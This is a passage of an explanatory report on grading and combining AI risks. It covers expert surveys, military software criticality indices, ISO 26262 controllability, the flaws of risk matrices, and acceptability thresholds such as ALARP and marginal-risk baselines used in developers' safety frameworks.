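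Saeri and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt the high figures. Their panel consists of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although they defined a catastrophe as requiring around 800 million deaths.

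The study's definition of catastrophe also matters. At $10 million per death, the rate implied by the top military grade, its $100 billion threshold for financial losses is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which is a hundredth of its threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level might not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on money because it is easy to quantify. A 20% estimate for catastrophe could therefore mostly reflect the chance of very large financial losses.

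It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks, because the study didn't cover their combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. A race between developers, for example, could make several of them worse at once. If the risks were instead independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

For a team releasing one model, the main obstacle is again the unit, because the experts estimated harm from all AI worldwide over five years. Their answers can help the team decide which hazards to examine first, but they don't provide a likelihood grade for its model.

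### Grading software by how much it controls

The Department of Defense grades how much control software has over anything dangerous, rather than the chance that the software fails, because control is easier to observe. Assessors combine this grade with the severity of the possible harm to get a "software criticality index", which determines how thoroughly the programme must check the software.

The power-line fault detector that Schnitzer and colleagues examined is a good example because the same classifier could be used for several jobs. A fault can start a wildfire and kill people, so the severity grade is catastrophic in every row.

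| The detector's job | Control category | Index | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches power on and off by itself, with no chance for anyone to step in | 1. Autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Raises an alarm that an operator must act on at once to prevent a fire | 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | The same |
| Proposes a switch that an operator must confirm, with independent backups if it is wrong | 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, without code analysis |
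| Gives an operator information that is useful but not needed to prevent a fire | 4. Influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |

A fifth category, for software with no effect on safety, requires no safety checks at all.

In the fourth row, where the detector gives advice, it doesn't need the analysis of its design and code that it would need if it acted autonomously. In the second row it also only gives advice, but it needs the same checks as the autonomous version because a missed alarm means a fire. Having a person act on the software's advice is therefore not enough to justify lighter checks. A detector can also move from the fourth row to the second without any change to its code, if operators come to trust it and stop looking at their other instruments.

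The index measures the effort required, not the risk, so an index of 1 doesn't make the software unacceptable. But if a programme skips the checks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the checks or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

An example in the standard's optional guidance rates any defect the checks reveal partly by counting barriers. The risk is high if no independent interlock stands between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap, serious if one interlock or human action does, and medium if two do. An assessor can count barriers without knowing a failure rate, but the count understates the risk if all the barriers could fail for the same reason.

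Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) examine the scheme for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. Index 1, the top of the scale, requires code analysis, which for ordinary software can include checking how each condition in the program affects its decisions. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned in training, so reading its code reveals little. They conclude that a machine-learning function whose failure could be catastrophic would probably be unable to pass all the checks at this level.

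They advise reducing the software's control until it fits the third category. They illustrate the problem with two fictional robots that carry hazardous packages. An image-recognition network takes over navigation near the recipient, and a delivery to the wrong person would be catastrophic. The advice is sound but often hard to follow because, as Nagy and colleagues note, the AI system may be the only means of analysing the data. If an operator can't check the detector's output against anything else, having them confirm it adds little protection.

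The categories are still in use, and in May 2026 the Air Force (2026) adapted them for one of its test centres, where it treats "serious" software risks as high. They fit language models less well because they assume dangerous hardware and an operator who knows what to do, whereas a chatbot does harm mostly through members of the public who believe it. The index also does not account for scale, so a chatbot that advises ten people gets the same checks as one that advises a billion.

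### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, takes more account of the people involved. Assessors assume that a malfunction happens, then ask how bad the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how many people could still avoid the harm.

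| Grade | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Extremely unusual situation | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% could |
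| 4 | | Over 10% of operating time | |

A lookup table converts the three grades into an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, the strictest. Adding the grades gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is below 7 or any grade is 0, ordinary quality management is enough.

A steering assistant might wrongly pull the car towards the next lane at motorway speed. A collision could kill, so severity is 3. Many cars spend over a tenth of their time on motorways, so exposure is 4. If the pull is weak, at least 99% of drivers with both hands on the wheel could correct it, which makes controllability 1. The total is 8, so the function needs level B.

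If the car has no driver, the malfunction, the road and the possible collision are all the same, but nobody in the car can correct the steering, and drivers in the next lane have little time to react. Controllability rises to 3, which brings the total to 10 and the level to D. The level is in between if the car has a driver, but drivers have come to trust the assistant and look away from the road. Perhaps only 95% of them would react in time, which makes controllability 2 and the level C.

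A higher level requires stricter methods of design, testing and review. ISO 26262 also sets target failure rates, but only for random hardware faults. At level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such rate for software, whose failures are systematic, and relies on the stricter methods instead. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard in military programmes because it is specific about these methods, while MIL-STD-882E does little to define which safeguards suit which level of risk.

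A drawback of this approach is that two steering systems can both satisfy level D even if one fails ten times as often as the other. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If a vision system works exactly as built but misreads an unusual scene, the failure falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448. Many machine learning failures are of this kind.

Controllability is still the most useful part of the scheme for AI developers to borrow, because they can measure it. To grade the insecure-code hazard, a developer could plant known flaws in a model's suggestions during a controlled trial and count how many programmers catch them. Experienced reviewers might catch nearly all of them. Beginners who can't read the code would catch very few. If an AI agent puts its own code into the product without review, nobody has a chance to catch the flaws.

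## Combining the scores in a risk matrix, and the errors this produces

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood grades along one side, severity grades along the other, and a risk class in each cell. To classify a hazard, a team finds the row for its severity and the column for its likelihood and reads off the class where they meet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes this example from a British defence standard, with A as the most serious class:

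| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable | Incredible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | A | B | C | C |
| Critical | A | A | B | C | C | D |
| Marginal | A | B | C | C | D | D |
| Negligible | B | C | C | D | D | D |

A critical hazard is in class A if it is probable and in class B if it is occasional. The class determines how senior the manager who approves the risk must be.

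Somebody has to fill in the matrix's cells before the team places any hazards. A committee can judge each cell separately, asking, for instance, whether a remote chance of a catastrophe should need the same approval as a probable marginal harm. Or it can number the grades of likelihood and severity, multiply the two numbers and set cut-offs for the product.

Some AI schemes multiply scores to rate a risk. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for ranking the risks of AI systems in operation, starts by multiplying a likelihood from 0 to 5 by an impact from 0 to 5. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability", which is higher when a hazard is harder to detect or predict. The evaluation gave the developer no credit for a precise method, because the developer's framework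 doesn't explain how to choose those three numbers.

Multiplying the grades can't reproduce the British table. If likelihood is graded from 1 to 6 and severity from 1 to 4, three cells have a product of 12, but the table puts "frequent and marginal" in class A and both "occasional and critical" and "remote and catastrophic" in class B. Adding the grades reproduces all 24 cells. A total of 8 or more is A, 7 is B, 5 or 6 is C, and anything lower is D. Adding can work better than multiplying, depending on how wide the bands are.

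### Why multiplying grades has no defined meaning

Severity and likelihood grades are ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between grades. Multiplying them assumes that those distances are known. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor grading patients' improvement from 1 (none) to 5 (a complete cure). A patient graded 4 has improved more than one graded 2, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 1 to 3 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 4.

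Replacing the numbers with others in the same order can change the ranking of hazards, which shouldn't happen if the numbers only show the order. Suppose hazard X has the second-lowest of five likelihood grades and the middle severity grade, while hazard Y has the highest likelihood and the lowest severity.

| Numbers for the five grades, from lowest to highest | X | Y | Ranked as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
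| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 | X |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 16 × 1 = 16 | Y |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (a low score is worse) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Y |

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but that multiplying them seems reasonable once they are written as 3 and 1.

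Multiplying three grades hides more of the differences between hazards. If each factor in the developer's score runs from 1 to 4, there are 64 combinations but only 16 possible scores, and nine combinations give a 12. One of these is a frequent, trivial hazard, and another is a rare, extremely severe one that is equally hard to detect. Krisper also objects to reducing a score because a hazard is easy to detect, since detection doesn't make the hazard smaller. Detection can help if the hazard leaves someone time to act. If the scale starts at 0, a 0 for likelihood makes the whole score 0, however severe the hazard. *CORTEX* mostly avoids this by giving rare and emerging risks a 1 or 2.

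People who multiply risk ratings sometimes acknowledge that the method lacks formal validity. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which scores risks in a form of radiotherapy, acknowledges this about multiplying its three ratings, and the same applies to averaging the scores of several raters.

Multiplication makes sense for actual quantities. A 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000, and a 20% chance of the same loss is twice as bad. Grades come close to this if all the bands have the same width and the lowest starts at zero, because a grade is then roughly proportional to the quantity it represents. But even then, the matrix can put hazards in the wrong order.

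### Cox's results

The best-known analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), compares the classes in a matrix with the quantity they are supposed to represent, which is likelihood times severity.

Cox's first complaint is that risk matrices have poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. For example, suppose that a two-by-two matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5, and that hazards are spread evenly across it. A hazard that is high on both scales always has a larger risk than one that is low on both, because likelihood times severity is above 0.25 for the first and below 0.25 for the second. All other pairs either share a cell or are in cells whose ranges of risk overlap, so the matrix can reliably rank only one random pair in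 eight.

The second error is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. The Ministry of Defence notes that risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100 when neighbouring bands differ by a factor of ten, as they often do.

A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Divide both scales into five bands, each 0.2 wide, and multiply the grades:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Actual risk |
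|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.39 (grade 2) | 0.39 (grade 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.152 |
| Hazard B | 0.41 (grade 3) | 0.21 (grade 2) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.086 |

B gets the higher score although A's risk is almost 1.8 times as large, so someone who relied on the scores and had money to fix only one of them would fix B. This happens because A is just below a cut-off on both scales and B is just above one on both, so rounding understates A and overstates B each time.

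Krisper repeats Cox's example about an earlier version of the US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills arguably count as frequent, so the larger one gets the higher rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger one.

Splitting a hazard into several entries can also lower its rating. Suppose a team divides an occasional, critical hazard into ten equally likely versions, perhaps one for each programming language in which a model writes insecure code. If each likelihood band is a tenth of the one above, each version is only remote, and the rating in the British table falls from B to C even though the total risk hasn't changed. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and warns that a matrix doesn't help people understand the aggregate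 risk, because it covers one issue at a time.

### Conditions for a coherent matrix

Cox also proposed three conditions that a matrix must meet to be minimally trustworthy. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them for a matrix whose classes, from lowest to highest, are coloured green, yellow and red.

- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
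- Betweenness: a small increase in likelihood and severity can't move a hazard straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get the same colour, at least as far as red and green are concerned.

Perfectly consistent colouring is impossible. All the points with a given risk, such as 0.2, lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe hazard has the same risk only if it is less likely. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Cox therefore enforces the condition only for the extreme colours and allows errors involving yellow cells.

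A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, for the same geometric reason. If it did, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would have part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green hazards would then have larger risks than some red ones, which breaks weak consistency.

The lowest row and column also cannot contain a red cell. A hazard in the lowest likelihood band can have a likelihood close to zero, so its risk can be close to zero whatever its severity. A red cell in that band would therefore include some hazards with a lower risk than a hazard near the top of the lowest green cell.

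With equal bands and three colours, these conditions leave only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix. The lowest row and column are green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid colouring, with four red cells in the corner where likelihood and severity are highest. Many organisations would find these colourings hard to accept because they make every hazard in the lowest likelihood band green, including catastrophes in the highest severity band.

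A matrix that meets Cox's conditions can still rank yellow hazards incorrectly. In the three-by-three version, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.99 is yellow and has a risk of 0.64, while a hazard with 0.68 on both scales is red but has a risk of only 0.46. The conditions guarantee only the distinction between red and green, so yellow doesn't reliably mean "medium risk."

### When a matrix is worse than useless

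Cox's most alarming result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Take the two-by-two matrix again, with both scales cut at 0.5. A hazard that is high on one scale is medium, and a hazard that is low on both is low. Now suppose that every hazard lies on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

No hazard on this line is high on both scales, because its severity and likelihood would have to add up to more than 1. The low hazards have severities between 0.25 and 0.5. Their risk is 0.125 at either end of that range and rises to about 0.141 in the middle, where severity and likelihood are both 0.375. The medium hazards have severities outside this range, and their risk is always below 0.125. For example, a hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 is medium, with a risk of 0.035.

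Every hazard rated medium therefore has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, 4/9 of random pairs contain one of each, and the matrix ranks all of those pairs in the wrong order. The remaining pairs are ties, which a coin toss orders correctly half the time. Using the matrix and breaking ties with a coin is right 28% of the time, whereas tossing a coin for every pair would be right 50% of the time.

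However, much of this comes from using only two bands. With five equal bands and multiplied grades, the matrix puts the same hazards in the right order about 64% of the time if a coin toss again settles ties, which is poor but better than guessing.

### Do AI hazards fit this pattern?

Many AI hazards are either frequent and mild or rare and extreme. A chatbot often gives slightly wrong answers, and it might conceivably help someone start a pandemic. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) also describes a selection effect for risks in general, which is that people work hardest to make the most serious harms rare. A model that often did catastrophic damage would soon be taken off the market. So likelihood and severity are probably negatively correlated for AI hazards.

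But a negative correlation isn't enough to make a matrix worse than random. On Cox's line, risk is largest in the middle, where hazards are moderate on both scales. Suppose instead that one hazard has a likelihood of 0.8 and a severity of 0.1, a second has the reverse, and a third has 0.2 on both scales. The correlation is still negative, but the matrix ranks the hazards correctly. It rates the first two medium and the third low, and their risks are 0.08 and 0.04 respectively.

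Vatanpour and colleagues looked for reversed ratings in real data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the infections rated medium still had larger calculated risks than those rated low. Risks within the low class varied a thousandfold, which is range compression. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a common, mild virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. Their curve bends the opposite way from Cox's line, so hazards of intermediate frequency have the smallest risks.

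Nobody knows which shape AI hazards follow, because nobody has good likelihood estimates for the extreme ones. Range compression is probably the more serious problem for AI, because one death and a million deaths can share the top severity grade. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing one person, and another has the same chance of killing a billion people. The expected deaths per year are 0.0000001 for the first and 100 for the second. The British table puts both in class C if "incredible" means less than 1 in a million, but it puts a frequent injury that makes someone miss a day's work in class A.

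### Matrices in the petroleum industry

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examined how oil and gas engineers use matrices. From 527 papers in the industry's main database, the researchers kept those published from 2000 onwards that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing repeated examples left 30 papers. The matrices in all 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules, and in eight of the papers a hazard coloured yellow could have a larger expected loss than those coloured red.

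One of their examples concerns what could follow if a well loses fluid during drilling:

| Outcome | Cost | Probability | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | $1 million to $5 million | 40% | 5 × 4 = 20 | $0.4 million to $2 million |
| Loss of well control | $5 million to $20 million | 10% | 3 × 5 = 15 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| Blowout | Over $20 million | 5% | 2 × 6 = 12 | Over $1 million, with no upper limit |

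The blowout ranks last by score, although a blowout that costs more than $40 million has a larger expected loss than the most expensive fluid losses. BP's Macondo blowout cost about $50 billion, but in the matrix it would get the same severity grade as a loss of just over $20 million.

JPT's summary of the review, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, reports that five of the 30 papers gave the lowest numbers to the worst grades, while the other 25 gave them the highest. This choice can reverse a ranking. Small changes to the width of the bands could also reorder the risks.

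The review is strong evidence that engineers build matrices badly, even when recommending them to others, but weaker evidence that matrices lead to bad decisions. Thomas and colleagues didn't compare the outcomes of companies that used matrices with those of companies that didn't. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and concede that using one may be better than doing nothing.

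### How people read matrices

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two randomised experiments with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks and answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. Each likelihood band was roughly five times as high as the one below.

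In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. The average scores out of 18 were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for the square cells, 7.8 for the growing cells and 7.2 for the text. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

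The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the scale labels. Some participants saw 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and colleagues told everyone that each level was five times the previous one. Average scores were 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the multiplying ones. The improvement remained large when the researchers excluded the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels.

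The labels seem to matter more than the grid. Among people who had a separate key, those who saw the multiplying numbers in plain text averaged 10.9, and those who saw them on a standard matrix averaged 10.3. Even the groups with the better scores got about 40% of the answers wrong. Trained safety engineers might do better, since most participants weren't used to matrices and the experiments tested comprehension rather than real decisions.

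The colours in a risk matrix may cause a different kind of error. Proto and colleagues (2023), quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, found preliminary evidence that people prefer to move a risk across a colour boundary even when another reduction would be more useful, though the effect didn't appear consistently. The Winton Centre's leaflet *Which risk should I fix?*, from the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports that highly numerate people were the most prone to it. They are also the people most likely to use matrices at work. A developer could make this mistake by paying for a small improvement that turns a hazard from red to yellow, instead of a larger improvement to another hazard that would stay red.

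### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most of them apply only when people use a matrix on its own. Talbot is a consultant who promotes software for building matrices, so he has an interest in defending them, but his arguments can be judged separately. He argues that a matrix is quick to use, keeps a workshop on track and gets people to discuss what could go wrong. He thinks this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

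He gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first rate a slip on the wet floor as unlikely. Then they check the incident reports, find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years, and raise the likelihood rating. The risk is still low, but a plumber costs so little that they should fix the leak anyway. This also illustrates Cox's point that risk classes are not enough to decide how to spend money, since they leave out what each safeguard costs and how much it would help.

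Talbot's further claim that no tool can reliably compare most pairs of hazards goes too far. Numerical estimates can rank two hazards whenever the estimated ranges don't overlap, even if a matrix would put both in one cell. He is also wrong that adding and multiplying grades give the same priorities. If hazard X has grades of 2 and 3 and hazard Y has grades of 5 and 1, X has the larger product (6 against 5) but Y has the larger sum (6 against 5).

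His better argument is that people only need a matrix to identify the risks that need attention. If a hazard is among the ten worst, it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. The Ministry of Defence likewise recommends using a matrix as a coarse first sift, after which analysts examine the most significant issues in more detail. Ranking hazards A and B in the wrong order then does little harm, as long as analysts examine both more closely.

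The defence is much weaker when the class determines the response. If A means "stop" and B means "ask a manager", a small rounding error can change the decision, and people have a reason to argue a grade down. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, choose estimates that managers will scrutinise less. It also advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, which would include many of the hazards of advanced AI.

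### Repairs

The most useful repair is to make each band a fixed multiple of the one below, usually ten times, and add the grades. This works because

log(risk) = log(likelihood) + log(severity).

If each grade represents a tenfold step, a grade is a rounded logarithm, and the sum of a hazard's two grades is a rounded logarithm of its risk. The International Maritime Organization's matrix for ships uses such a sum. Each total covers a hundredfold range of risk, so two hazards whose totals differ by one can be ranked in the wrong order. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is right, provided that the grades are correct and no band is open-ended.

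Multiplying grades from logarithmic scales undoes the benefit of using them, because it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper describes a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's scales, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's annual total at about 100, which seems to be a slip.) Adding the grades gives both a 5, which is too coarse to separate them but doesn't reverse their order. Adding also requires bands of equal width on the logarithmic scale, so it wouldn't work well with the US military likelihood grades, where "remote" covers a factor of a thousand.

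Numerical anchors help people choose the right grade. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found that assessors in industry tended to rate likelihoods near the middle of the scale and severities too high. An anchor such as "between one and ten deaths" leaves less room for these biases than the word "severe". Talbot adds that the hazard must be specific enough to grade. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage or a stolen briefcase, but two teams could plausibly agree on how often untrained staff will post the wrong file to the company's website.

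Assessors can also show their uncertainty by marking a range of cells instead of one. Suppose a team thinks the likelihood of a critical hazard is between remote and probable. In the British table, that range runs from C to A, so the team needs a better estimate before it can choose a response. If the hazard were negligible, the same range would run only from D to C, and a better estimate would probably not be worth the effort.

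Krisper would go further and replace the matrix with a simulation. Assessors would estimate a range for each quantity, a computer would draw thousands of random values from those ranges, and the results would form a curve showing the chance of losses above any given size. Managers could then compare that curve with the losses they are willing to risk. The curve preserves the difference between a $20 million blowout and a $50 billion one. Simulation takes more work than a matrix, however, and needs defensible ranges. A team with forty hazards might reasonably use a matrix to find the five or six that justify the extra work, and also simulate any hazard whose severity grade has no upper limit, whatever its score.

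## Acceptability thresholds: how much risk is too much

An acceptability threshold is the level of risk above which an organisation or a law forbids an activity from going ahead unchanged. Every risk matrix contains one, because somebody has decided which cells mean "stop". But the committee that filled in the cells may never have worked out how many deaths a year it would accept. Older industries have had to be more explicit about how much risk they accept, and most of the ideas for AI thresholds come from them.

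### Absolute limits

The simplest threshold is a number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, each such failure would have at most about a 1 in 330,000 chance of happening in a year. Nuclear regulators use similar limits, as Behrens and Özcan describe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

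| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor per year |
| French reactors | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| UK nuclear plants | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

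The numbers are hard to compare because they concern different events. Damage to a reactor's core doesn't necessarily hurt anyone if the building around it holds, so American regulators accept a frequency of core damage a hundred times higher than that of a large release of radioactive material.

An absolute limit is the same for every operator and doesn't loosen when a competitor becomes careless. But it is only useful if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's failure probability from the failure rates of its parts, but they can't do this for a neural network. Nobody could therefore check whether a chatbot met a one-in-a-billion limit.

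Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Developers then have to prove that their products are safe enough. AI developers, by contrast, mostly set their own limits. Other industries often got their limits only after an accident, so this is less unusual for a young industry than it may seem. The United States, for instance, introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed.

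A company can also set a limit based on how much risk it can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Ziosi and colleagues list this "risk-bearing capacity" among the standard techniques. It is sensible for deciding how much money to stake on a product, but it is a poor way to limit hazards to other people because it counts harm to them only as far as the company has to pay for it.

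### ALARP

Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers than on ALARP, which requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The two British numbers in the table divide risks into three regions. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and the operator doesn't normally have to look for further reductions. A risk between the two is tolerable only if reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth.

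Suppose an AI system sets the doses for 5,000 dialysis patients, each of whom has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of dying from a dosing error. If a regulator applied the same two numbers to each patient, the risk would fall in the middle region. The system would be expected to cause 0.1 deaths a year, and a nurse who checked every dose could halve that. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the check is worth £100,000 a year. If it cost £200,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit isn't "far more" than the benefit. If it cost £2 million a year, twenty times the benefit, the hospital could refuse.

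No exact ratio determines when a safeguard stops being reasonably practicable, though regulators tend to expect more spending as a risk gets closer to the unacceptable region. Behrens and Özcan note that the British regulator therefore has to judge each plant individually. The operator submits a safety case, a document in which it sets out the hazards and argues that reducing the risk further would cost too much, and updates it when the plant changes.

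An advantage of ALARP over a fixed limit is that operators have to keep improving after they meet the limit. It is harder to apply to AI because the dialysis calculation depends on knowing that the nurse halves the risk, and nobody has a comparable figure for most AI safeguards, as Khlaaf and colleagues conceded about Codex. ALARP still gives clear answers about cheap safeguards. If a filter costs almost nothing and blocks some harmful requests, the developer should use it, even without exact numbers. The answer is less clear for expensive safeguards with uncertain benefits, where ALARP mainly requires a developer who leaves one out to justify that decision.

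ALARP also needs its upper limit. Without one, an extremely dangerous system would pass as long as its developer had done everything practicable to make it safer.

### Relative rules and marginal risk

European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Under this rule, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A regulator can apply this without deciding how many deaths are acceptable, but the limit then depends on how much risk people tolerated before. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so driverless cars would pass if they replaced every human driver and killed 39,000 people a year.

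Relative rules are attractive for AI because a comparison is often possible when an absolute estimate isn't. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows how well the old process works, because its outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or were never recorded. People call it safe only because it has been around a long time. Chen and colleagues argue that an organisation should then compare the two processes.

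Developers of the most capable models use a similar idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. If a model explains how to make a poison that any search engine also explains, withholding the model protects hardly anyone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to models whose weights anyone can download. A release that only replicates cheap, widely available abilities adds minimal risk. However, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

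Marginal risk can also be easier to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk in a world where nobody uses language models. For cyberattacks, assessors can estimate this baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then estimate how much the models change each step of an attack. The method works less well for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier rate to compare with and the marginal risk is therefore the whole risk.

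Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on marginal risk should be absolute, such as a number of extra deaths, rather than a percentage increase. In a country with 100,000 fatal heart attacks a year, a 5% increase would mean 5,000 more deaths, but sharks kill so few people that a 5% increase in deaths from sharks would mean less than one.

### When the baseline moves

The choice of baseline matters more than the definition suggests. Williams and colleagues list four: human performance, the world at some earlier date such as 2023, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. The last two change whenever the company or its competitor releases a new model.

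Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack starts at 1%, and each new model is allowed to add up to 0.25 percentage points to the risk from the models already available. Twenty models that each add 0.2 points would all pass, and the chance would reach 5%. If developers had to measure every model against the original 1%, the second would fail because the total increase would be 0.4 points.

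Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each model can appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) go further and warn of exponential growth in risk. Risk would grow this way if the rule limited percentage increases. At 10% per model, twenty models would multiply the risk by 6.7. Limiting the increase in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

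The open-weight framework has a similar problem. It prescribes the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, a model that needed an outside audit in January might need only a simplified evaluation by December, even though it is just as capable and just as useful to criminals.

Using competitors as the baseline creates a further problem. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did this, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that weakening them didn't meaningfully increase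 the overall risk, stay more protective than the other developer, and publicly acknowledge the change.

The reasoning is sound in some cases. If criminals can already get everything they want from one unprotected model, protecting a second one achieves little. But Williams and colleagues point out that a developer would have to know how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work, and that developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. The reasoning also holds only if the second model leaves the total risk unchanged, which is unlikely for harms that depend on the number of users. If chatbots make some vulnerable people's delusions worse, a second careless chatbot with as many users of its own roughly doubles the harm. People may also be able to combine two models to do something that neither could do alone.

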